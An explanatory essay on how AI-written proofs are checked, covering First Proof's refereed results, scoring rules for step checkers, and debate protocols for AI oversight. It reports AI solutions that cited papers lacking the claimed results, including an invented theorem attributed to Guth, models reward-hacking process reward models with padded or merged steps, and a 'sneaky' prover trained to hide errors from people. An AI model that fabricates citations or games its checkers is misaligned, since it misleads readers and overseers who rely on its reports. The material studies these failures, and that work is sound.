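AI systems now write proofs for specialists, and the gaps in these proofs are often where specialists most need an argument. Much of the evidence comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with ten research problems from fields such as geometry, probability and algebra. Each contributor had a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and first tried the candidates on several AI models, none of which solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes.

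Four AI systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check or improve the answers: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. First Proof ran all four itself between 28 May and 1 June 2026. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours, and solutions could be up to 12 pages long. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions.

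About 30 expert mathematicians refereed them, mostly in person at Harvard, without knowing which system had written which solution. Two or three experts read each one. The editors then combined their reports into a single decision:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
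| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The first two grades counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two more received at least one that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted its run, so its results may understate what Momus can do. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls the boundary for a pass "somewhat murky" and gives the best system's score as six or seven.

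The boundary served as a practical test for routine gaps. When referees were unsure how to grade an error or a gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the field repairing it. If the referee would trust the repair without reviewing it, the solution needed only minor revisions. The test depends on whether a suitable reader could certainly supply the missing lines, however many there are.

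According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Sometimes the solutions appealed to "standard arguments" for a key fact, and sometimes they cited papers that did not contain it. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Nikhil Srivastava, one of the editors, described this as an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail for the most difficult ones.

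#### Gaps that turned out to be routine

Problem 2, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of an old question about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. One referee found a step in the UCLA solution unclear. The step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the solution passed, but an expert had to analyze the gap before anyone could call it routine.

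How hard a step looks also depends on what the reader already knows. Schwartz had worked on the original question off and on for about four years before publishing a solution. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that solution could solve Problem 2 fairly quickly, and that someone who did not know it might need years.

#### Gaps that were true, or probably true, but hard

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, which concerns matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors), presents it as a known fact that a certain formula describes objects of the required kind. It cites two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they had only some ideas for a proof. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors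 rejected it.

ChatGPT did something similar with Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras (collections of operators). For the main technical result, it cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. A referee judged that the approach works but needs significant further argument. ProofCouncil's solution also followed a workable approach, and a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it. The problem's contributors had expected a strong graduate student to solve it in two or three weeks, so these repairs were a sizeable part of the work.

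The gap in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 was harder to see. The problem was whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every one, which allows a set of exceptions that has probability zero under one long-run pattern. A second pattern could lie entirely inside that set, so a proof of uniqueness has to deal with the exceptions. ChatGPT had itself called this the key point. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by proving a closely related fact for all starting points, using an estimate that impressed the referees. The claim ChatGPT needed was therefore probably true, but proving it was most of what the problem required.

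The most extreme case is ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4, on metric geometry. It includes a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem and attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such statement. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the invented theorem, so a checker who took cited results as given would have approved every step.

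#### Gaps that were false or open

Problem 3 concerns a set of weights that add up to 1. A coin that lands heads with probability p is flipped for each weight, and the weight counts if the coin lands heads. The task is to find every p for which the counted weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, at least two must count to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 0.352.

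The UCLA solution relied on a lemma that compares general weights with equal ones. It presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the cited sources do not contain it, and the referees found a counterexample. ChatGPT's solution also relied on a comparison lemma that its sources do not contain, and supported it with only a single line and a citation. The referees noted that even a slightly weaker version of this lemma would yield a form of Csóka's conjecture, which nobody has proved.

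#### How much weight the pattern can bear

Abouzaid and colleagues do not report how many solutions skipped a hard step. By a rough count of the editors' summaries, about nine of the 22 failed solutions relied on a key claim that the AI system had asserted, or credited to a source, without proving it. In several others, the system tried to prove a false answer or admitted that its solution was incomplete. An admitted gap is much easier for a checker to deal with because the checker doesn't have to find it.

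The choice of problems may have made hidden gaps more common. When a problem has a short proof that needs one unusual idea, the difficulty is concentrated in a few lines, so a system without the idea can still write most of the proof. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the systems seemed to be missing one critical and unexpected idea on some of the unsolved problems, and that on others they had the right approach but did not manage all the details. Proofs whose difficulty is spread over a hundred pages might fail in other ways.

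Unlike step checkers, the referees also had whole solutions to read and knew the fields, which is probably why they noticed so many of these gaps. The editors remark that a non-expert would have found it hard to isolate the error in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5.

### The third batch

First Proof ran a third batch in October 2026, with ten new problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts graded the solutions on 8 and 9 October. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the graders scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately. A wrong solution could now receive a negative score, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no proof.

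*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for all five systems. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or more.

| System | Main model or models | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
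| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download | 0 |

Siege submitted proofs for five of the ten problems, and three were correct. Declining to answer the other five spared the referees some bad proofs, but two of the proofs it submitted were still incorrect. At least one system solved each of the ten problems.

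In its press release, First Proof (2026) credits ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model with gains of two problems each over the second batch. The June editorial decisions give ProofCouncil six passes, which would make its gain three. Either way, the best systems now leave fewer fatal gaps on problems of this kind, since a proof without its main step should not count as correct. But the two batches used different problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

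The press release gives no figure for skipped hard steps, but it reports on citations and clarity. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. So even when an AI proof is correct, a reader may struggle to find the reasons for a step or to confirm that a source supports it.

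### Asking for more detail

A reader who doubts a step will naturally ask for its proof. Euler's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes shows why Lamport wants authors to expand a proof one level further than seems necessary.

Euler argued that any solution of a³ + b³ = c³ would lead to a smaller one, and so on without end, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. One line of his argument states that if p and q have no common factor and p² + 3q² is a cube, then there are whole numbers s and t with

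p = s³ − 9st² and q = 3s²t − 3t³

To justify this, Euler factored p² + 3q² as (p + q√−3)(p − q√−3). When two whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a cube, each is a cube. Euler applied the same rule to his two factors. If p + q√−3 is the cube of s + t√−3, multiplying out gives the two formulas above.

Someone who knows the rule for whole numbers may find this step obvious. But the rule depends on every number having only one factorisation into primes, and numbers of the form p + q√−3 lack this property. For example, 4 equals both 2 · 2 and (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3), and none of these factors breaks down further within the system. Euler's formulas are correct, but they need a different argument. To find the gap, a reader would have had to keep checking after the step seemed obvious and ask why the rule applies to these numbers.

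This example also shows the limit of expanding steps. Expanding "no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes" produced a page of mostly easy algebra and one hard line that contained the original difficulty. Further expansion helps only if somebody supplies the missing idea, which nobody can currently do for a lemma that amounts to an open conjecture.

Asking for more detail can still be informative if the prover then admits that it has no argument, but AI systems do not always do this. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements, yet some of the solutions contained the invented theorem in Problem 4 and the unsupported lemma in Problem 3. The harnesses also tried to check their citations, but the referees still found many failures. Asking for a reason at every step can lead a prover to fill a gap with something that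 does not justify the step.

#### The cost in length

Expanding every step quickly makes a proof long. If a proof has five steps and the author expands each into five more, the second level has 25 steps. Continuing the same way gives 125 steps at the third level and 625 at the fourth, for a total of 780.

Expansion on demand requires much less reading. The reader expands one of the five top-level steps, then one of the five steps beneath it, and so on. Four levels take 20 lines instead of 780. But the reader sees only one branch at each level, so the method depends on choosing the step with the problem. A reader who cannot tell a hard step from an easy one will often expand the wrong branch and be falsely reassured.

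Current AI checkers do not reliably judge which steps need more detail. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted unjustified leaps in reasoning and also rejected valid proofs for omitting routine steps.

Extra detail in the wrong places also makes human checking harder. Referees found the UCLA solution to Problem 1 so pedantic in places that they had trouble following the argument. The same system's solution to Problem 9 explains that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Its solution to Problem 6 was essentially flawless, but one referee found it quite difficult to check line by line because it interleaved technical arguments without stating their purpose. Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the batch's main findings was how hard the solutions are to check.

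Having the author point out the difficult part may help more. First Proof required its contributors to describe the novelty and strategy of their own proofs before the test. The description for Problem 8 divided the proof into three tasks: guess that the answer is yes, construct a certain map, and verify that the map always produces the right kind of object. It gave an advanced AI system a 60 to 70 per cent chance on the first two and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a clear and correct verification. The gap in ProofCouncil's solution appears to lie in that verification. A checker with this description would have known which step to check most carefully. This approach depends on an honest author who understands the proof, since a prover that wanted to hide a flaw could direct attention elsewhere.

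### When the checker and the writer use different step sizes

A program can settle some disputes about obviousness by trying to fill in the missing inferences. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to undergraduate mathematics. A student types a proof in ordinary language or uploads a photograph of handwritten work. AI models translate the proof into code for Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean checks the code, and the system reports the results in ordinary language, so the student can revise the proof without reading any Lean code. Guo and colleagues studied how 23 participants used the system, which was also used in a course.

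The student, the program and the course may each need a different amount of detail. Lean needs much finer steps than people normally write, so the system has to add reasoning before Lean can check anything. The system breaks the student's text into the smallest statements that stand on their own, so if one written step contains two assertions, it checks them separately. It reports the results at the student's level of detail, since a list of every formal inference would make the useful comment hard to find.

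The course creates the opposite problem. Suppose a student must prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and writes, "a and b are even, so a + b is even." Lean's mathematical library already contains this fact, so the program can verify the step at once. But the student has skipped the whole exercise, which was to write a = 2m and b = 2n and conclude that a + b = 2(m + n). Guo and colleagues point out that a formally valid proof may be unacceptable in a course if it omits an intermediate step the instructor requires. LeanSide therefore gives students "large-jump warnings" that a verified step could use more justification.

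Those warnings distinguish whether a conclusion follows from whether this reader should accept it without an explanation. The word "obvious" combines the two judgements. As automatic provers improve, they can fill larger gaps, so a successful check is weaker evidence of how much of the reasoning the author supplied. Guo and colleagues don't want the system to silently repair a flawed argument, because the student would then not learn whether their own reasoning worked.

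A failed check is ambiguous too. LeanSide marks an assertion yellow, with an error message, when it cannot verify it. The assertion may be false, or true but too hard for the prover, or the system may have mistranslated the student's sentence. The interface shows the student how it interpreted each step, which helps with mistranslations. Telling a false assertion from a hard one takes further work, such as a search for a counterexample. Such a search would find n = 40 almost immediately for n² + n + 41, but it would run forever on the claim about cubes, and failing to find a counterexample would not prove that claim.

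## The case that a strategic prover can exploit the choice of steps

Students who use LeanSide usually want to know whether their proof works, so they gain little by hiding a gap from it. But if developers reward an AI system in training whenever a checker accepts its proof, a flawed proof that passes gets the same reward as a sound one. Some people cite this difference to argue that the value of step checking depends on who chooses the steps. A pass is weaker evidence when a prover chose the steps in order to pass, even if an honest author might have divided the proof in exactly the same way.

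### A toy model of hiding a flaw

Suppose a proof consists of 20 equal units of reasoning, one of which is flawed. The prover groups the units into steps, and the checker examines each step once and never rejects a sound one. If the flaw is in a step of d units, the checker finds it with probability 1 − d/10, which is 90% for a one-unit step and zero for a ten-unit step.

| How the prover divides the proof | Chance that the checker finds the flaw |
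|---|---|
| 20 steps of one unit | 0.9 |
| 4 steps of five units | 0.5 |
| 10 steps of one unit and one of ten units, which contains the flaw | 0 |

In the lopsided division, 10 of the 11 steps are sound and easy to check. The average step is shorter than two units, compared with five in the division into four steps. The checker still has no chance of finding the flaw, because only the size of the step containing it matters.

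An honest author could divide a proof in the same lopsided way, for example by writing out the parts that were hardest to discover and compressing the rest. With an honest author, the flaw is equally likely to be in any unit, so it lies in a one-unit step half the time and the checker finds it with probability 0.45. Suppose that half of all submitted proofs contain one flaw and the rest are sound. When an honest author's lopsided proof passes, the probability that it is flawed falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. If the prover always puts the flaw in the long step, every flawed proof passes and the probability stays at 0.5. If the proof is divided into 20 one-unit steps, the probability falls to about 0.09, whether the author is honest or strategic.

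The prover only needs to know which half of the proof is doubtful, not exactly where the flaw is, and can then put that half into one step. Many of the AI solutions that First Proof's referees read were roughly like this, with detailed routine steps and brief hard ones, though the referees' findings don't show that any system wrote this way in order to pass.

Limiting the size of steps would help. If no step may exceed two units, the checker finds the flaw with probability at least 0.8 however the prover divides the proof. Barkallah and colleagues impose a similar limit by requiring modules to be short, but their limit applies to the length of the text, and a short line such as "this is obvious" can stand for ten units of reasoning.

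### What different scoring rules encourage

Many automatic checkers give each step a score between 0 and 1, and developers combine the scores into one number for the whole proof. How they combine them affects how the prover would best divide the proof into steps. Suppose a proof has five steps, and the checker gives four of them 0.9 and the faulty one 0.2. The prover could add five trivial steps that score 1 each, such as restatements of the problem. Or it could merge the faulty step with a neighbour, so that the fault is harder to see and the merged step scores 0.5.

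| Scoring rule | Original proof | With five trivial steps added | With the faulty step merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Padding can raise a sum without limit. An average cannot exceed 1, but padding still raises it because each trivial step dilutes the low score. Padding does not raise a product or a minimum, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing and a trivial step is never the worst one. But both rise when the prover merges the faulty step with another, and so does the average in this example. The minimum also stays the same when a prover repairs only one of two steps tied for the lowest score.

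Multiplying step scores can discourage detail even in a sound proof. If the checker gives every step 0.98, the product is 0.67 for a proof of 20 steps and 0.90 for the same proof in five steps. The prover gains by merging steps because the checker scores long steps the same as short ones. If each of the 20 steps really has a 0.98 chance of being right, independently of the others, a step that combines four of them should score 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. Five such steps give a product of 0.67 again, so merging brings no gain if the checker lowers its scores for longer steps by the right amount. The checker in the toy model instead becomes more likely to pass a faulty step as the step grows.

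### What happened when developers rewarded steps

Developers have run into these incentives while training models to solve mathematical problems. They had AI models called process reward models score each step of a solution, then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave a small Qwen model a reward for correct final answers plus the sum of its step scores. The model began to write many more steps and became less accurate than a model rewarded for final answers alone. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote five steps with headings such as "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then kept adding steps that were each a single word or an emoji. The examples in the paper scored only 0.12 to 0.20,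 but every positive score raised the total, which reached 146.42.

They proposed two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so extra steps cannot raise the total. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. These differences largely cancel when added, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. Both repairs made training more stable. Under Clip, however, a good step scores 0 and a doubtful one scores below 0, which gives the model an incentive to omit or merge doubtful steps. The reward for a correct final answer counteracts this incentive, but developers training a model to write proofs often have no final answer to check.

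Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on the minimum. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 rounds, even when they also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems. By round 80 the models averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 per cent before training. With the minimum, and no checks of final answers, the average rose to 49.3 per cent. Around round 270, however, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scored each step without access to later steps, and it gave these empty steps high scores.

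The number of steps also depended on how Cheng and colleagues compared solutions. When one version of their method penalised solutions with more steps, the model ended up writing a single, very long step. They concluded that some gaming was inevitable when a model trained only on such scores, although a better rule could delay it. Also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training with the minimum stable and raised the average to 53.3 per cent.

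Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models could use more steps or fewer, depending on how the steps were rewarded. When the share of steps marked correct made up 40 per cent of the reward, models split simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with ordinary additions spread over several intermediate calculations. When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step, because one correct step out of one is a perfect score. Under another rule, padding weakened the checker, which identified only a few of the wrong steps as solutions grew longer.

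Models in the same study also learned to attach an unrelated problem that they could solve. The checker gave the attached solution full marks, while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. In a proof, this would break condition 5, which requires the last line to be the claimed theorem. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules, such as allowing only one final answer.

Step checks did help when these researchers had the checker explain and judge every step, then rewarded only its verdict on the whole solution. With the format rules in place, a model trained this way averaged 47.4 per cent on six tests, against 43.9 per cent for a model trained on known answers. Changing the number of steps could do little to raise the reward, since the reward was not based on the step count.

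A penalty for extra steps can lead a model to merge steps. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, trained models to write shorter solutions by counting each paragraph as a step and penalising solutions with more paragraphs than the shortest correct one. The models first dropped redundant steps, as intended, but then began to combine several steps in one paragraph, so the number of paragraphs fell while their average length rose. Wu and colleagues stop training once the outputs no longer get shorter.

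More recent guides to training describe similar problems. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. Its example reward subtracts 0.3 if a solution goes in circles without reaching the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that earn a reward for each step on a website and keep filling in fields without submitting the form. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cautions that rewarding a model for plausible steps may make it both more convincing and less reliable.

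None of these experiments shows a model choosing the size of its steps to hide a flaw in a proof. The mathematical problems had final answers, and the changes in step size were a by-product of training, which made whatever scored well more common. The experiments are evidence that training makes steps larger or smaller depending on which earns more reward.

### Selection without intent

Developers can produce a similar effect without training, by generating many proofs and keeping those that pass. Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs, of which 1 per cent are sound, and the checker passes 90 per cent of the sound proofs and 2 per cent of the unsound ones. It accepts 90 sound proofs and 198 unsound ones, so only 31 per cent of the accepted proofs are sound. If half the proofs had been sound, the same checker would have accepted 4,500 sound proofs and 100 unsound ones, and 98 per cent of those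 accepted would have been sound. A checker's approval can therefore be reliable on exercises but unreliable on open problems, where most attempts fail.

Selecting the proofs that pass also favours some ways of dividing a proof into steps over others. Suppose half of the 9,900 unsound proofs have small steps and pass 1 per cent of the time, and the other half have large steps and pass 3 per cent of the time. The checker still accepts 198 of them, but about three-quarters of these have large steps. If the sound proofs are evenly split, two-thirds of all the accepted proofs have large steps. Training the model on the accepted proofs will then teach it to write larger steps, without any attempt to hide anything.

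Repeated attempts at the same theorem have this effect too. If the theorem is false and each version of the proof has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 50 versions passes is 0.64. A checker who sees only the version that passed may take it for a first attempt.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the toy model, smaller steps or a more careful checker would expose the flaw. An obfuscated argument is harder to deal with because neither side can find the flaw with the computation they have, even though both know there is one. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 while working on debate, a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue about an answer and a human judges the result.

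In a recursive debate, one debater supports a claim by dividing it into subclaims. The opponent picks a subclaim to challenge, the first debater divides that one too, and so on until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge. The human reads only one branch of the argument, which saves a lot of work but relies on the opponent to pick a branch that contains a flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the difficulty with an example that they credit to Barnes, in which a debater falsely claims that a number is prime. A small version looks like this:

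1. No whole number from 2 to 29 divides 8,051.
2. No whole number from 30 to 59 divides 8,051.
3. No whole number from 60 to 89 divides 8,051.
4. So 8,051 is prime. Reason: a number above 1 that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 89.7 here.

Step 3 is false, because 8,051 = 83 · 97, and anyone with a calculator can discover this. Suppose 8,051 is replaced with the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure for finding evidence that a number is not prime, to become confident that a factor exists without learning what it is. They then know that one of the ranges contains a factor. But nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of such a number, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

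The opponent can therefore only guess which range to challenge. If the dishonest debater divides every range into ten, a random guess picks the right part one time in ten. The debate then needs about 300 divisions to reach a single number, so the opponent has practically no chance of guessing right every time.

The induction behind step checking still holds here, since some step must be the first to reach a false conclusion, but it gives no way to find that step. A checker can instead reject the conclusion directly with the Miller–Rabin test, but an opponent in classic debate can't win this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that a debater has to identify a flaw in the other side's argument, so a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument.

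A prover can exploit the choice of steps without planning to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, and they think debaters in some settings are likely to end up using them. One remedy is a 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen and two colleagues that makes debaters write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. An honest debater can then always win without excessive computation. This is close to the view that checking every step is enough if the proof is explicit, and it has the same drawback, which is that somebody has to write everything down.

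### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released their own protocol in 2025. It removes the need for the opponent to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then chooses one subclaim to examine further and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. The two systems repeat this process with the chosen subclaim until the last level, where a human judges whether the remaining claim is true. The prover receives points for correctly labelling a probability as too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error.

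Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but nobody knows which. The estimator can consistently give each claim a 0.9 chance of being true and still give no chance of all ten being true.

The prover must now show that one of the estimates is wrong. A range picked at random probably contains no factor, so the estimate of 0.9 is off by only 0.1. Dividing into ten again reduces the typical error to about 0.01. The prover earns very little, and the estimator never had to find the factor. A step checker who gave each of the ten claims 0.9 and multiplied the scores would get 0.35 for the whole argument, which is far too high because multiplication treats the possible errors as independent.

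The main theorem uses a number ρ (rho) to measure how sensitive a conclusion is to mistakes in its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. A small ρ means that the argument is stable. If the debate has d levels, the theorem guarantees two things:

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose divisions are stable, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator.
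- For any prover there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin.

A prover that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly can therefore earn at most about 60 per cent of what an honest and fully competent one is sure to earn. Training that maximises earnings should push the prover towards correct answers. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each division is small. The amount of computation includes a factor of 8 to the power q, where q is the number of subclaims in a division. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

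The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a particular false claim may still win. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

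Mathematical proofs fit the stability requirement badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A few bad studies would not change the majority, and ρ is 4. But a proof that needs all n of its steps can fail because a single step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1/n chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is at least n. An honest prover with a correct proof may then lose the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that a future protocol could demand Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

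### A test for every division

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol that tests each division of a claim before anyone examines the subclaims. The prover divides its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those statements. If the sensitivity is above a limit agreed beforehand, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

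Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support a method, and therefore that most do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. A random choice among the 66 then finds a misreported paper at least a quarter of the time, so the sensitivity is at most 4. If the prover instead claims that exactly 50 papers support the method, one misreported paper is enough to change the majority. A random choice might find it only one time in 50, and under a sensitivity limit of 4 the prover would lose immediately.

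With a limit of ρ and d levels of debate, each run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For a limit of 4 and three levels, that is 1/64 per run, so 300 runs catch the false claim with about 99 per cent probability. Dividing each claim into 99 subclaims for three levels would produce 970,299 final claims to check. The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each individual question and the opponent's strategy does not depend on what the prover does.

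The protocol saves no work on a proof that needs every step. The sensitivity of such a division equals the number of steps, so a limit of 4 rules out dividing the proof into five or more steps at once. A prover could stay within the limit by dividing the proof into four parts, each part into four smaller ones, and so on for four levels, giving 256 steps. But if one step is false, each run is guaranteed only a 1/256 chance of catching it, the same as checking one of the 256 steps at random.

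Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn the human's judgements only by asking about one final claim at a time. Their bound implies that a checker who wants to be right with probability at least 0.9, whether or not the proof is sound, must ask about at least 80 per cent of the steps in such a proof, or at least 205 steps out of 256. Spot checks can therefore support a claim about the majority of a large literature, but they are not enough for a proof whose steps are all necessary.

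The test also does not measure how much reasoning each subclaim contains. In the toy model, merging ten units into one step reduces the number of necessary steps from 20 to 11, so the division looks less sensitive even though the flaw is now impossible to find. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the human judges every final claim correctly. Anyone using the protocol would have to make sure that the final claims are small enough for the human to do so.

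### Taking the choice away from the prover

The most direct reply is that the checker should divide the proof. If the checker in the toy model cuts every proof into one-unit steps, it finds the flaw with probability 0.9 whatever the prover intended. In practice, who sets the boundaries varies. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains that some developers instruct the model to mark its own steps, while others split the text by a rule, for example at points where the model was very unsure which word to write next.

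The checker can also regroup steps after judging them. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), the checker merges neighbouring steps that received the same verdict and gives each merged block a single reward, so repeating correct steps adds no reward. This addresses padding, but it doesn't catch a flaw inside a step that the checker wrongly passed.

For proofs, the checker's main difficulty is reasoning that the prover never wrote down. The checker can cut a ten-unit step into ten pieces if it fills a page, but not if it consists only of the words "by standard arguments". The checker would then have to supply the missing reasoning, and might approve a better proof than the prover submitted.

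A checker could instead make the prover expand any step on demand. If the prover in the toy model has to split its ten-unit step into single units, the chance of finding the flaw rises from 0 to 0.9. But a checker who can ask for only one expansion, and cannot tell how much reasoning each step contains, picks the long step one time in 11 and finds the flaw with a probability of about 0.08. And in the prime number example, a dishonest prover can answer every request for more detail for as long as the debate continues.

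Developers can also train provers to write proofs that are easy to check. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games for this purpose in 2021. A verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while a prover learns to convince it. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

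This is evidence that training can make honest solutions easier to check and that a model rewarded for hiding errors can learn to hide them from people. Because the reward covered any way of hiding an error, the result does not show that step size played a part. The method also requires developers to know the correct answers during training, and they would not know the answer to an open conjecture.

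Debate is meant to work without known answers, but it needs other assumptions. Buhl and colleagues list three for their proposed safety argument: that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, and that the models do not avoid effective strategies during training. The third might fail if, for example, a model always withheld a good counterargument to hide it from its developers, because training would then never reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

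## Experiments that compare step checks with reading the whole proof

A checker who judges one step of a proof may see all of the remaining text, some of it, or none. Seeing less could help, because the checker has only one short inference to think about and no fluent argument around it to make it look right. But it could also hide an assumption that the step depends on. For example, the line "x² = 4, so x = 2" is wrong on its own, since x could be −2, but right if the proof began by assuming that x is positive. A checker who sees only this line will reject it even when the proof made that assumption. A checker who has learned to presume that such lines are justified elsewhere will accept it even when the proof didn't.

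Researchers can find out which effect is stronger by having AI systems check the same proofs and varying how much of each proof the systems see. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Their results depend heavily on what each group counts as a wrong step.

### How experts labelled the steps

Many of these experiments use Hard2Verify, the collection of AI-written competition proofs in which people have graded every step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of the 52 people who graded them, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took 90 minutes to grade on average and another 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours.

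The graders could see the whole solution and a reference answer. They marked a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was good. For example, a solution that states 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8 has two wrong steps. If a proof left out a case, so that no written line contained the mistake, they marked the last step as wrong.

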